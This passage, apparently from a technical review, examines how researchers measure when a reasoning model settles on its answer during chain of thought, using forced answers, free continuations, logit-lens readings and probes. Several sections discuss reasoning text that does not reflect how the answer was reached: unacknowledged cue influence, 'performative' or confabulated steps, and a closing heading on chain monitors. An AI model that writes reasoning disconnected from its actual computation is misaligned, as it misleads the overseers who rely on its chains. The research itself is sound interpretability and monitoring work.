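The shape of the curve depended more on the type of model than on whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence. The reasoning models had flat, high curves for the suggested answer, and their chains acknowledged that influence more often than those of the instruction-tuned models. After a correction for random answer changes, the rates were 33% to 72% for the reasoning models, depending on the model, cue and question set, and 0% to 11% for the instruction-tuned models.

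The rising curves are weaker evidence than the flat, high ones. Without reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 20% of CSQA's five-option questions right, the same as guessing. Its curves may have started low because forcing an answer failed to bring out one that was already determined, in which case part of the rise came from the measurement starting to work. QwQ-32B's curves do not have this problem because they started high, which shows that forcing an answer worked from the start.

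### How often the first answer lasts

*Chain-of-Probe* applies a simpler criterion to four open models. Each model had to give an answer before reasoning and after every sentence of it, and a case counted as "early answering" if the same option led every time. On MMLU, several models did this in nearly half of the cases.

Like the answer comparisons in the 2023 experiment, this criterion does not depend on how high the probability is. The share of curves that are both flat and high can therefore be no larger than the share of early answers, and is probably much smaller.

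Accuracy was generally more than 20 percentage points higher when the model answered early than when its leading option changed. The researchers attribute this gap to question difficulty rather than to reasoning doing harm, since models tend to answer easy questions correctly at once and switch answers on hard ones. When reasoning changed an answer, it corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Early answering was less common in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

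On open-ended questions, a model's first answer lasts less often than one might expect if its answers were fixed in advance. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. It reads a question, usually with some retrieved articles, and gives a short answer, such as a person or place. The researchers had it answer each question ten times after an empty thinking section and ten times after reasoning freely.

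On the main test of 302 questions, the forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning 67% of the time. On two sets of questions from a different news source, the figures were 64% and 56%. The confidence the model stated in its reply was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

That holds for many of the questions, but on a third of the main test, reasoning changed the model's usual answer. On about two-thirds, it also made the leading answer more probable, so many of these cases would not give a flat curve. Comparing the most common answers is also of little use for understanding a single chain. A smaller model from the same family gave its most common answer in only 66% of runs at the lowest sampling temperature and in fewer at higher ones, so the question alone often did not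 determine that model's answer in a particular run.

Reasoning rarely improved the forecast, and it raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and left it unchanged in 72%. In the other 24%, the model presumably switched to a different wrong answer. The correct answer was usually missing from the model's list of likely candidates before reasoning.

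Forecasting may involve less to work out than mathematics. If the articles don't contain the relevant news, more reasoning can't supply it. The researchers sorted the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over different answers. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the third where the probability was most concentrated, 35% to 39% in the middle third, and 9% to 13% in the third where it was most spread out. A first answer can therefore last either because the model has already solved the problem or because it can't improve on a guess.

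### Reasoning that could have changed the answer

A model may use its chain to check an answer it already favors. If the model finds no mistake, the curve stays flat and high. If it finds a mistake and changes its answer, the curve starts low and rises, because researchers plot the probability of the final answer. Researchers who look only at flat, high curves therefore exclude every chain in which a check overturned the first answer.

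Suppose that 1,000 chains begin with some option at 0.95 or higher and that checking overturns it in 40 of them. The other 960 have flat, high curves, which do not show whether the model checked anything. To find out how often reasoning changes the answer, a researcher has to select chains by how they begin and then count how many end in a different answer.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's chains in *Reasoning Theater* illustrate the difficulty. In the one described earlier, the model went through the options three times and nothing changed. In the other, it considered how two versions of Python treat a certain data type, which led it to correct its answer at step 38. Someone reading either chain partway through could not have known whether the rest would matter.

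Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to rule out checking as an explanation. They tracked the correct answer's probability with the logit lens, a method that turns a model's intermediate activations into next-token probabilities. They called a step "confabulated" if the probability moved by less than 0.02 and the logit-lens reading conflicted with the text about whether the model had reached the answer. The leading answer never changed during any of the 1,704 confabulated steps, which came from 314 chains. They argue that real verification would have changed it at least sometimes.

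This result follows almost entirely from how the steps were chosen. A check that overturned the answer would have moved the probability by far more than 0.02, so it could not have been in the sample. The sample would include checks that confirmed the answer, but on the probability curve they would look exactly like empty text.

In another test, the researchers cut the chain at a flat step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut at a random step. They take this as a sign that the text at flat steps is unnecessary. But they chose the flat step where the correct answer's probability was highest, which would raise accuracy whether or not the later text mattered.

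Li and colleagues' text-swapping test is more convincing. In 1,733 chains, they replaced one flat step with text of the same length from another question's chain, kept everything else, and made the model answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered it by about 2 points. The flat steps therefore mattered less than others, though no single step mattered much. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, however, swapping out the flat steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the answer can evidently depend on text that leaves the curve flat.

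### Answers that the model reaches twice

A model may also have an answer immediately and then work it out in the text. Li and colleagues describe a distilled 14-billion-parameter model that had to find the fastest of five runners. The correct name had a probability of 0.97 from the first step. In the next ten steps, the model correctly calculated the runners' average speeds, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03 in a step. The early preference and the calculation agree, so we can't tell from the curve whether the final answer came from one or both.

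Cases where the curve and the written reasoning disagree are more informative. On a physics question, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option B a probability of at least 0.89 through 15 steps, but its written calculation arrived at 0.5 meters per second instead of 1.58. The model then wrote that its result matched none of the options. If it answers B after such a calculation, the answer can't have come from the calculation.

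However, reasoning can affect the final answer even when the model already has it. In the addition study described earlier, one version of Olmo repeated the wrong sums in its chains on ten problems that it could solve without reasoning.

An early preference can also influence the answer by shaping the reasoning the model writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly a model favored one option before reasoning and compared this with the reasoning it then wrote. Most of their analysis concerns Mistral-7B on everyday-knowledge questions. The model usually kept a strong preference after reasoning, whether or not the preferred option was correct. When the preference was strong, the chains of thought were also shorter, explained the chosen answer more and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

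Four other language models also voted on which answer each chain supported. The more confident Mistral-7B had been in a wrong answer at the start, the more often its mistakes came from a chain that supported the wrong answer. Its final answers still followed the chains about as reliably. One interpretation is that the early preference shaped the text, which then produced the answer. If so, the question determined the answer, but the text was still a step in producing it.

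These correlations have other possible explanations. An easy question could produce both a strong preference and a short chain. The preference might also affect the text and the answer separately. Wan and colleagues reduce the first problem by comparing questions of similar difficulty in parts of their analysis, but they do not alter the preference to test its effect.

A flat, high curve supports the claim that the model could have given this answer from the question alone. It can't show that the reasoning could not have changed the answer, or that the model reached the answer without using the reasoning text.

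### Changes that a flat curve conceals

A curve may also look flat because of the scale. Here is an invented chain in which the probability stays between 0.96 and 1:

| | Question only | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Odds | 32:1 | 66:1 | 24:1 | 124:1 | 999:1 |
| Log-odds | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, this curve is nearly level at the top. In log-odds, its rise from 0.970 to 0.999 is almost as large as a rise from 0.50 to 0.97, and the chance of a different answer falls from 3 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Log-odds also make visible the dip at step 2, where the odds fall from 66:1 to 24:1. The leading answer is the same throughout, so the model settled on it before the reasoning, but the text affected how strongly the model favored it.

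Saturation of this kind is common in the models that people most want to study. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes the answer-token probabilities of reasoning models as "heavily saturated", because their uncertainty lies along the reasoning and not at the answer. The text of a chain can also keep the answer's probability near 1. On everyday-knowledge questions about images, Welch and colleagues found that chains mentioning the predicted answer more often tended to give it a higher final probability, even when it was wrong. When Li and colleagues measured the effect of their text swaps on the answer's probability, most readings were already close to 1, which left little room to detect a difference.

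Log-odds magnify measurement errors along with real changes. A small change in probability changes the log-odds by about 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, a factor of 4 at p = 0.5 but about 1,000 at p = 0.999. A reading of 0.999 with an error of up to ±0.0005 has log-odds anywhere from 6.5 to 7.6. Before interpreting a small movement near p = 1, a researcher should repeat the readings with a different answer suffix to see whether the movement recurs.

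Averaging over many chains can also make a curve look flat. Suppose that in each chain of a large set, the final answer's probability is 0.95 at every step but one, where a doubt lowers it to 0.35. If these dips are spread evenly over 20 steps, the average curve is flat at 0.92, even though every chain has a step at which the model would probably have given a different answer.

Dips like this occur in real chains. In one example from *Chain-of-Probe*, the probability of the final answer, C, fell sharply after the second sentence, which wrongly named the relation between the Earth and the Moon as the main cause. That matched option A, but the model still answered C. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect faulty reasoning from a curve's highest value, lowest value and largest drop. An average curve would have lost most of this information. When models resampled their chains until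 the classifier accepted one, the share of chains that GPT-4 judged free of errors rose from 62% to 75.5%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues rescale every chain to a common length before averaging, so their flat curves are open to this objection. An average also hides changes that affect only some chains. If reasoning raises the final answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in a tenth of all chains and does nothing in the rest, the average rises by only 0.08. On StrategyQA, the question set they use to illustrate flat curves, reasoning raised the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5 models by 8 and 9 percentage points, so it must have changed at least that share of their answers.

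### When the curve is flat and low

The simplest explanation for a flat, low curve is that the model has not yet computed the answer. It may need several written steps and have no answer until the last one. Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret the distilled models' late rises this way and suggest that the whole chain was necessary. This explanation is plausible for the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, where even QwQ-32B got only 40% right without reasoning and 93% with it.

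It is much less plausible that a model needs its chain of thought to find the answer on everyday-knowledge questions. Without reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 19% of CSQA right, just below the 20% expected from guessing, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same underlying architecture, got 87%. After reasoning, both scored 86%. The distilled model is unlikely to have needed a chain of thought to recall what a bank or a library is for when the other model did not. More likely, forcing an answer failed to draw out what the distilled model knew.

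The entropy of the early readings supports the same conclusion. On CSQA, the distilled models' entropy before reasoning averaged 0.59, on a scale where 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread over the options. A model would have that value if it gave one option a probability of 0.73 and divided the rest equally, while a model with no information and no bias would be close to 1. The distilled models favored some options but did no better than chance, which suggests that their early probabilities reflected a bias toward certain letters rather than the content of the options.

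If the first readings were partly arbitrary, the 65% figure for changed answers is too high a measure of how much the distilled models relied on reasoning. With five options, a first answer picked at random would differ from the final one 80% of the time, even if the model had known the final answer all along. The failure did not appear on the LSAT's reading comprehension questions, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 86% both with and without reasoning.

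A curve can also be low because it follows the wrong token, such as a bare option letter when the model is about to write the option's name. In a related example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum value of an expression and wrote an inequality showing that it was at least 16. At that point, the logit lens gave the answer, 16, a probability of 0.00. After the next sentence, which said that the minimum was 16, the probability was 1.00. The model had already written 16 when the probability was 0.00, so the low value can't mean that it had yet to find the number. The researchers suggest that the lens may detect the answer token but not knowledge of the solution.

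Mixing flat and low curves with flat and high ones can distort a study's conclusions. Li and colleagues count a flat step as confabulated if the probability is either above their threshold before the text gives the answer or below it afterward. Gemma 3 27B's design compresses its output probabilities, and they counted all 5,880 of its mismatches as confabulated. The model also never met their criterion for settling early, so many of these steps were probably flat and low. They treat the result as an artifact of that model and also report totals that exclude Gemma.

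A flat, low curve by itself shows only that the method did not produce this answer at those points. If the reading is still low after the complete chain, just before the model gives the answer, the method has failed and the earlier readings should not count as evidence.

### Tests that separate the explanations

| Pattern | Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
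| Flat and high | The text has no effect | Replace the chain with one that argues for another answer | The model keeps its first answer |
| Flat and high | The chain checks the answer | Start chains from a wrong proposed answer | Many chains reject it |
| Flat and high | The model works the answer out again | Change a number in the text and let the model continue | The final answer follows the changed number |
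| Flat and high | The scale is saturated | Plot log-odds, using two different suffixes | Both curves move at the same steps |
| Flat and high on average | Dips come at different times | Record the lowest reading in every chain | Many chains have a low minimum |
| Flat and low | The model has not computed the answer | Use a suffix that works on questions the model can answer at once | The reading rises after the calculation but before the model states the result |
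| Flat and low | The suffix fails | Try other suffixes at the same cuts | One of them gives a high reading |
| Flat and low | The curve follows the wrong token | Let the model write out its forced answer | It gives the same answer in another form |

When a test alters a number in the text, the model may correct it and keep its answer, which would look as if the text had no effect. Researchers can catch some of these cases by checking the continuation for an explicit correction, but a model can also correct the number without writing the correction out. An answer that follows the altered number is clearer evidence, because it shows that the text can determine the answer even when the curve was flat and high.

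## When forced answers and free continuations disagree

In the invented train problem, the forced-answer probability of C was 0.46 after the first sentence, while 97 of 100 free continuations ended in C. Real chains often show gaps like this. The model may already have worked out the answer, but the answer suffix fails to elicit it. Or the model may still have to work out the answer, and nearly always does so if it can continue.

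Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, favor the first explanation. They tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each with thinking mode on and off, and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. They cut each chain at every tenth of its length. At each cut, they sampled eight free continuations and forced one answer by appending a suffix that ended with an open answer box. Both readings track the correct answer, regardless of which answer the original chain reached.

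### Forced answers a tenth of the way through

On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B with thinking gave the correct forced answer on 34% of problems at the 10% cut, while at least six of the eight free continuations were correct on 70% of problems. These figures show the gap most clearly because both cover the same 500 problems. The paper also gives the figure for free continuations as 82% in a diagram and 75% in a comparison of question sets. According to the abstract, forcing fails on 42% of the cases in which continuing works. That percentage matches 208 of all 500 problems, but 208 would be 59% of the roughly 350 problems on which at least six continuations were correct.

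The comparison of question sets gives these figures for the 10% cut:

| Model | MATH-500, free / forced | GPQA Diamond, free / forced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 70% / 25% | 64% / 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 74% / 21% | 60% / 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 75% / 34% | 73% / 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 76% / 29% | 65% / 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% / 22% | 82% / 19% |

gpt-oss-120b's 19% on GPQA is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the suffix often failed to produce a usable answer.

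The accuracy gap between forced answers and free continuations closes as the chain grows. In a finer-grained test on 50 math problems, forced answers from Qwen3-32B were right 32% of the time at 2% of the chain and 91% of the time at the halfway point. Free continuations stayed near 90% throughout and were slightly less accurate than forced answers at the halfway point.

Two of the failures show that a forced answer can miss a sign or give an intermediate value. One problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100, which is −50. At the 10% cut, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. The forced answer still lacked the minus sign 80% of the way through the chain. The other problem defines f(x) = 2^x and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The nested values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. All eight continuations reached 256, but the forced answer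 was 4. Wang and Zhu describe this 4 as f(1), but it is f(f(1)), the second of the four values.

They sort the 208 failures into very short outputs (59%), intermediate values (30%) and near misses such as a wrong sign (11%). They attribute the very short outputs, which are one or two characters long, to the suffix triggering a premature answer. But 50 and 4 are that short too, so this group may contain many more intermediate values and sign errors. If so, most failures would look like unfinished calculations, which fits the second explanation better than the first.

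### What the suffix contributes

Wang and Zhu also tried five suffixes on 100 math problems at the 10% cut. The table shows how often the forced answer was correct:

| Suffix | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with answer box | 35% | 27% | 26% |
| More natural wording, with answer box | 41% | 28% | 23% |
| "answer is" | 35% | 29% | 18% |
| "Final answer:" | 17% | 16% | 11% |
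| Prompt for a bare number | 5% | 22% | 0% |
| *Free continuations, for comparison* | 80% | 78% | 94% |

No suffix closed the gap, which was always at least 39 percentage points, so a badly chosen suffix can't be the whole explanation. Changing the wording still moved the 32-billion-parameter model from 5% to 41%. The height of a forced curve early in the chain therefore partly reflects the suffix, and two studies with different suffixes could report very different starting points for the same model.

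Wang and Zhu explain the gap as a shift in the model's output distribution that the suffix causes. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any event E:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

"The answer is correct" is one such event. The difference between the free and forced probabilities of a correct answer therefore can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions:

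free_i(correct) − forced_i(correct) ≤ d_TV(free, forced)

If the free probability is 0.80 and the forced probability is 0.35, the distributions are at least 0.45 apart. This bound holds for any two distributions, so we can't use it to distinguish a model that had the answer but failed to express it from one that had not yet computed anything.

The prediction that more unusual suffixes produce larger gaps is more specific, and the average gaps follow the predicted order exactly. However, Wang and Zhu ranked the suffixes by their own judgment of how unusual each was. Three of the five average gaps are within 3.4 points of one another, and the order differs between models.

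Part of a measured gap can also come from how the model's tokens are chosen. Wang and Zhu sampled the free continuations but always took the most probable token for the forced answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 after the suffix and a wrong one has 0.45. Sampling would give the correct answer 40% of the time, but taking the most probable answer would never give it. Such cases may largely cancel out over many problems. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found that the choice of method changed forced-answer accuracy by only 0.7 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

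### Reasoning that continues after the end-of-thinking marker

Some studies force an answer by inserting only the end-of-thinking marker, with no phrase asking for the answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models may keep reasoning after the marker. They inserted it partway through chains from four reasoning models, at points chosen by two existing early-stopping methods, and counted how often the model later wrote a second marker.

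The average rate over five question sets ranged from 1.3% for Qwen3-14B to 33.9% for QwQ-32B. When the models ended their reasoning themselves, they never wrote a second marker. The rate also depended on how much reasoning the researchers cut off. For a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it was low when they removed less than a fifth of the chain and about 40% when they removed more than nine-tenths.

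The text before the second marker looks like ordinary reasoning. In the distilled model's affected responses on AIME 2024 problems, it had a median of 4,674 tokens and contained the word "Wait" 22 times, while the text after the marker had a median of 463 tokens and no "Wait". Across question sets, the text before the second marker tended to be longer when the cut had removed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67. Such a response is closer to a free continuation than to a forced answer, although a researcher who collects only the final answer would record it as forced.

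Placing an answer phrase before the marker almost eliminated the problem, reducing the distilled model's rate from 16.3% to 0.1%. Ballon and colleagues' suffix for the Qwen3 models has this form. Forbidding the second marker made the responses longer and less accurate. Koh and colleagues also increased later tokens' attention to the inserted marker, which lowered the rate to 3.8%. This suggests that the marker sometimes has too little influence on what follows.

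Zhou and colleagues saw a related effect when they closed the thinking section of 160 unfinished chains without adding an answer phrase. In 69% of the responses, no boxed answer appeared within the next 220 tokens. The boxed answers that did appear matched those obtained with the usual suffix 82% of the time. A study that lets a model write after the marker should therefore check for a second marker and for missing answers. A single-token reading prevents further reasoning, but much of the probability may fall on words that would resume it. This is another reason to report the total probability on the answer options.

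### Predictable answers that the model has not computed

Continuations from an early prefix can reliably recover an answer that the model has not yet computed. This would happen with the long multiplications that Bachmann and colleagues mention. If a model that writes out its working almost always answers 4,729 × 3,816 with 18,045,864, the free-continuation probability of that number is near 1 before the model has computed any digits. Reliable recovery therefore does not by itself show that the model "knows" the answer before it can say it, as Wang and Zhu conclude.

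An answer is predictable if repeated runs nearly always end with it. It is determined at a given point in the chain if the text still to come can no longer change it. In the multiplication, the answer is predictable from the start but not determined, because altering one partial product would change it. Free continuations can't show this difference because each one includes the remaining working.

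Wang and Zhu's controls suggest that many of their early answers are of this kind. On math problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, it was right 87.6% of the time when it started from the question alone and 89.0% when it continued from the first 10% of the reasoning, a gain of only 1.4 percentage points. Another of their comparisons gives 71.8% for the run without a prefix, which would be consistent with the 87.6% if it counts all 500 problems rather than only the solvable ones.

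Wang and Zhu reply that the prefix contains an answer the model has already computed, which is why the model can recover it with or without the prefix. But if the model does as well without the prefix, its success with the prefix is not evidence that the prefix contains the answer. Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in early prefixes with random ones, which lowered the success of continuations only from 97.5% to 94.8%, and they take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded. But the question was still intact, so the model could have solved the problem again from scratch.

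The length of the continuations is even harder to reconcile with the model already having the answer. From the 10% cut, Qwen3-32B's continuations on math problems averaged 2,276 tokens, compared with 2,163 in the rest of the original chains. One might expect shorter continuations if the model already had the answer. It could still write a long explanation of an answer it had, so length alone is not conclusive, but together with the low forced accuracy it suggests that the model still had to work out the answer.

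Wang and Zhu place commitment at the first cut where enough continuations are correct, six of eight for the thinking models. On average, Qwen3-32B reaches this point 25% of the way through its chains with thinking and 39% without. The paper calls the remaining 75% and 61% of the tokens "post-commitment", but the model may need many of them to produce the correct answer, even though it is already predictable. Chains average 2,878 tokens with thinking and 698 without, so the model reaches the commitment point later with thinking, after roughly 720 tokens rather than 270. On the programming problems, commitment came at 12% to 15%, barely after the first cut. For most of these problems, the correct solution was probably just as predictable before the model wrote anything.

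The extreme case is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* proves that restarting a greedy chain from any point must reproduce the original ending, because the model picks the same token as before at each step. The free-continuation probability is therefore 1 at every point of every greedy chain, even if the forced answer keeps changing. Sampling at a very low temperature comes close to this, so near-perfect agreement among such continuations is weak evidence of commitment.

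In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used Bigelow and colleagues' resampling method on the small model Llama-3.2-3B. In one problem, a book sells for $27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the percentage profit or loss if it sells for $25.75 instead. The book cost $25, so the answer is a 3% profit. At the 114th token, the model happened to write "loss", and the probability shifted sharply from the correct answer to "3% loss".

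The researchers then tried to push the model toward the correct option by changing its activations at different points in the chain. This intervention worked fairly often before the word "loss" and hardly ever afterward. On this question, its success and the correct option's free-continuation probability had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The answer became predictable and hard to change at the same point, because the model had written a wrong step into the chain. In the multiplication, the answer would be predictable long before it became hard to change, and only the intervention distinguishes that case from this one.

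### Why the average for a fixed answer stays level

Free-continuation probabilities have a property that forced ones lack. Choose an answer a in advance, before looking at how any chain ends. From a prefix c_i, the model may write many different next steps s, and each leads to its own new reading. The chance of ending in a is the average of those readings, weighted by how likely each step is:

free_i(a) = Σ_s P(next step = s | c_i) × free_(i+1)(a | c_i, s)

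The right-hand side is the expected value of the next reading, so

E[free_(i+1)(a) | c_i] = free_i(a)

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The current reading already averages over every way the chain might later improve or go wrong. If the readings for C were going to rise from 0.6 to 0.7 on average, the reading of 0.6 would have been wrong. The readings of a single chain still move up and down, but nobody can predict the direction from the text so far.

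Suppose that a model must answer C or D and has no basis for choosing. The first sentence it writes moves the probability of C to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, and the second settles the answer. Over many chains, the average readings are:

| Point in the chain | C | D | Answer finally given | Answer currently ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After sentence 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
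| After sentence 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the second sentence, C has a probability of 1 in half the chains and 0 in the other half, so its average is still 0.50. The answer finally given has a probability of 1 in every chain. Its average after the first sentence was 0.68 because 80% of chains end in the answer that had a probability of 0.8 at that point, and the other 20% end in the answer that had 0.2 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

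The average for the final answer would therefore rise from 0.5 to 1 even if the two sentences were just coin tosses. Bachmann and colleagues proved that this kind of average can never fall, and a rise in it is not evidence that the text contains useful reasoning.

The averaging property holds only if the continuations are sampled in the same way as the original chains, with the same temperature and limit on total length, and the chains have not been selected by their endings. Researchers can therefore check a study by comparing the average free probability of the correct answer near the end of the chains with the accuracy of the complete chains. The two should be close.

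Qwen3-32B's complete chains were right on 82% of Wang and Zhu's math problems. When the model continued freely from a partial chain, its accuracy was 82% at the 10% cut, according to their diagram, and 81% at the halfway point, as expected from the property. It then fell to 68% at the 90% cut. Wang and Zhu suggest that later text disturbs an answer the model could already recover, but this would also have lowered accuracy at the earlier cuts, because those continuations also run to the end.

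A difference in length limits is a more likely cause. In at least one of their experiments, a continuation could be at most twice as long as the rest of the original chain. When a 2,878-token chain is cut at 90%, that limit is about 580 tokens, and a model that starts to recheck its work may run out of tokens. Bachmann and colleagues' combined limit avoids this problem.

### The answer available now and the answer at the end

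Zhou and colleagues base their analysis on the difference between the two readings. At each point in a chain, they compare the probability that the model would be right if stopped there, which they call "commitment", with the probability that it will be right if it continues, which they call "verdict". Commitment in this sense can change at every step and does not mean the model has settled on an answer.

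The two readings meet at the end of the chain, where the answer available now is the final answer. The free reading earlier on is the expected value of that endpoint. Subtracting the forced reading gives the change that the remaining reasoning should bring on average:

free_i(correct) − forced_i(correct) = E[forced_n(correct) − forced_i(correct) | c_i]

In the train problem, the difference after the first sentence is 0.97 − 0.46 = 0.51, so the rest of the chain should raise the probability of a correct forced answer by about 0.51. Wang and Zhu's gap has the same meaning when both readings use consistent rules. It measures how much the model would gain from further reasoning, regardless of whether it needs that reasoning to compute the answer or only to express it.

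A free curve alone can't show whether further reasoning helps. Zhou and colleagues give an example of two chains with the same free reading, a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the model answered now, it would have a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and a 25% chance in the second. Further reasoning therefore lowers accuracy in the first chain and raises it in the second.

One experiment measured how often a model loses a correct answer by forcing answers every 512 tokens in math chains from the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In 379 chains, a forced answer was correct within the first 2,048 tokens, and four new continuations were sampled from the first such point in each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, so the losses came from a small number of problems. At the 12 points where the original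 chain had gone on to a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations were right, compared with 98.0% at the others. A model can therefore be much more likely to lose a correct forced answer on some problems than on others.

In another test, the researchers took 90 of these points and inserted a sentence that pointed out a supposed error and gave a wrong answer. Forced answers were then correct only 32.2% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4% of the time. Yet 93.6% of free continuations still ended correctly, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A sudden fall in a forced curve may therefore mean only that the chain has just mentioned another answer.

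Zhou and colleagues also show that averaging forced readings by token position can mislead. Easy problems tend to finish early, so the chains still running after 3,000 or 4,000 tokens are mostly hard ones. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of unfinished chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by 8.3 points. Comparing each chain only with itself showed an increase of 8.5 points, but the departure of easier problems lowered the average by 16.8. Rescaling every chain to the same length avoids this bias because all the chains stay in the average.

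### Following every answer at once

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) track the free-continuation probabilities of all the answers together. They tested sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on school-level math, algebra and science questions. Every 16 tokens, they sampled 16 continuations and recorded the share that ended in each answer. The method takes a lot of compute, since a 240-token chain needs 256 continuations.

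One reason to keep all the answers is that entropy doesn't show which answer is ahead. If a chain switches from giving C a probability of 0.9 and D 0.1 to the reverse, its entropy is the same before and after. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore count how often the leading answer changes and add up how far the probabilities move between cuts. They use the staying rule for commitment, with a threshold of 0.8 for any one answer.

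Commitment times varied more between chains from the same model and question set than between models or question sets. As a fraction of the chain, the standard deviation was 0.32 within these groups, compared with 0.16 between the models' averages and 0.07 between the question sets' averages. A model's average is therefore a poor predictor of when any single chain commits. The model still had more influence than the question set, which agrees with *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*.

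Some of the variation within groups must be sampling noise, because the researchers apply their measures to the raw shares. To count as a commitment, an answer must appear in at least 13 of the 16 continuations. An answer with a true probability of 0.9 falls short by chance at about 7% of cuts, which delays the measured commitment. Noise also makes the estimated probabilities move by about 0.14 between neighboring cuts, even when two answers stay equally likely.

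Instruction-tuned models committed earlier than their base models and were more accurate. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 delayed commitment in a comparison of four models.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also sort chains by what happens to the correct answer. In a "rescue", it starts behind and ends ahead. In an "escape", it starts ahead but loses its lead by the end, and the final answer is wrong. They connect escapes with overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model away from a correct answer. But if the correct answer starts with a free-continuation probability of 0.6, that probability already implies that 40% of the chains will end in a wrong answer, and many of these will count as escapes. An escape is evidence that further reasoning did harm only if the model would have answered correctly when stopped earlier, and free continuations do not measure that.

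## Comparing output probabilities with the model's internal activations

A model that has worked out an answer but fails to give it when forced to answer should have different activations from one that hasn't worked it out yet. Researchers therefore look for the answer in the activations, mainly with probes and the logit lens.

### Two ways to read an answer from activations

At one token and one layer, the activations form a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies this list by a table of weights W, adds a constant b for each answer, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

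P(answer) = softmax(W h + b)

To train the probe, researchers record activations from many chains, label them with the answers the model eventually gave, and adjust W and b until the probabilities fit the labels. They then test it on new chains.

The probe can be simpler for yes-or-no questions. Suppose h has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) in chains that end in "yes" and (1, 2) in chains that end in "no". The difference between the averages is w = (2, −1). A new chain with h = (2.5, 1) gets a score of w · h = 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. This is higher than 2.5, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe predicts "yes".

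The logit lens needs no training. Normally, a model rescales the last layer's activations and multiplies them by its output matrix U, which has one row per token, to get the logits. The lens does the same with the activations of an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ(token) = softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ))

The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

A model's activations can contain an answer that its output probabilities don't show. In the middle of a sentence, the output probabilities are for the next token, but the activations may also carry information that the model will use at later tokens through attention. Reading the activations also avoids the answer suffix, which can fail to elicit information the model has, as seems to have happened with the distilled models on everyday-knowledge questions.

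The logit lens has less of this advantage. In the last layer, it reproduces the raw next-token probabilities, which depend heavily on grammar. In earlier layers, it finds an answer only if the model stores that answer in a form close to the one the output matrix decodes.

A probe is more flexible, but it may pick up a pattern that merely goes along with the answer. The usual training method rewards it for estimating this quantity:

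P(final answer = a | activations)

The probe estimates the free-continuation probability from the activations instead of by sampling. An ideal probe would give C about 0.94 at the start of the invented train problem, before the model has added anything. A high reading may therefore mean only that the answer is predictable, and even high probe accuracy doesn't show that the model has computed the answer.

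### A probe, a forced answer and a monitor on the same chains

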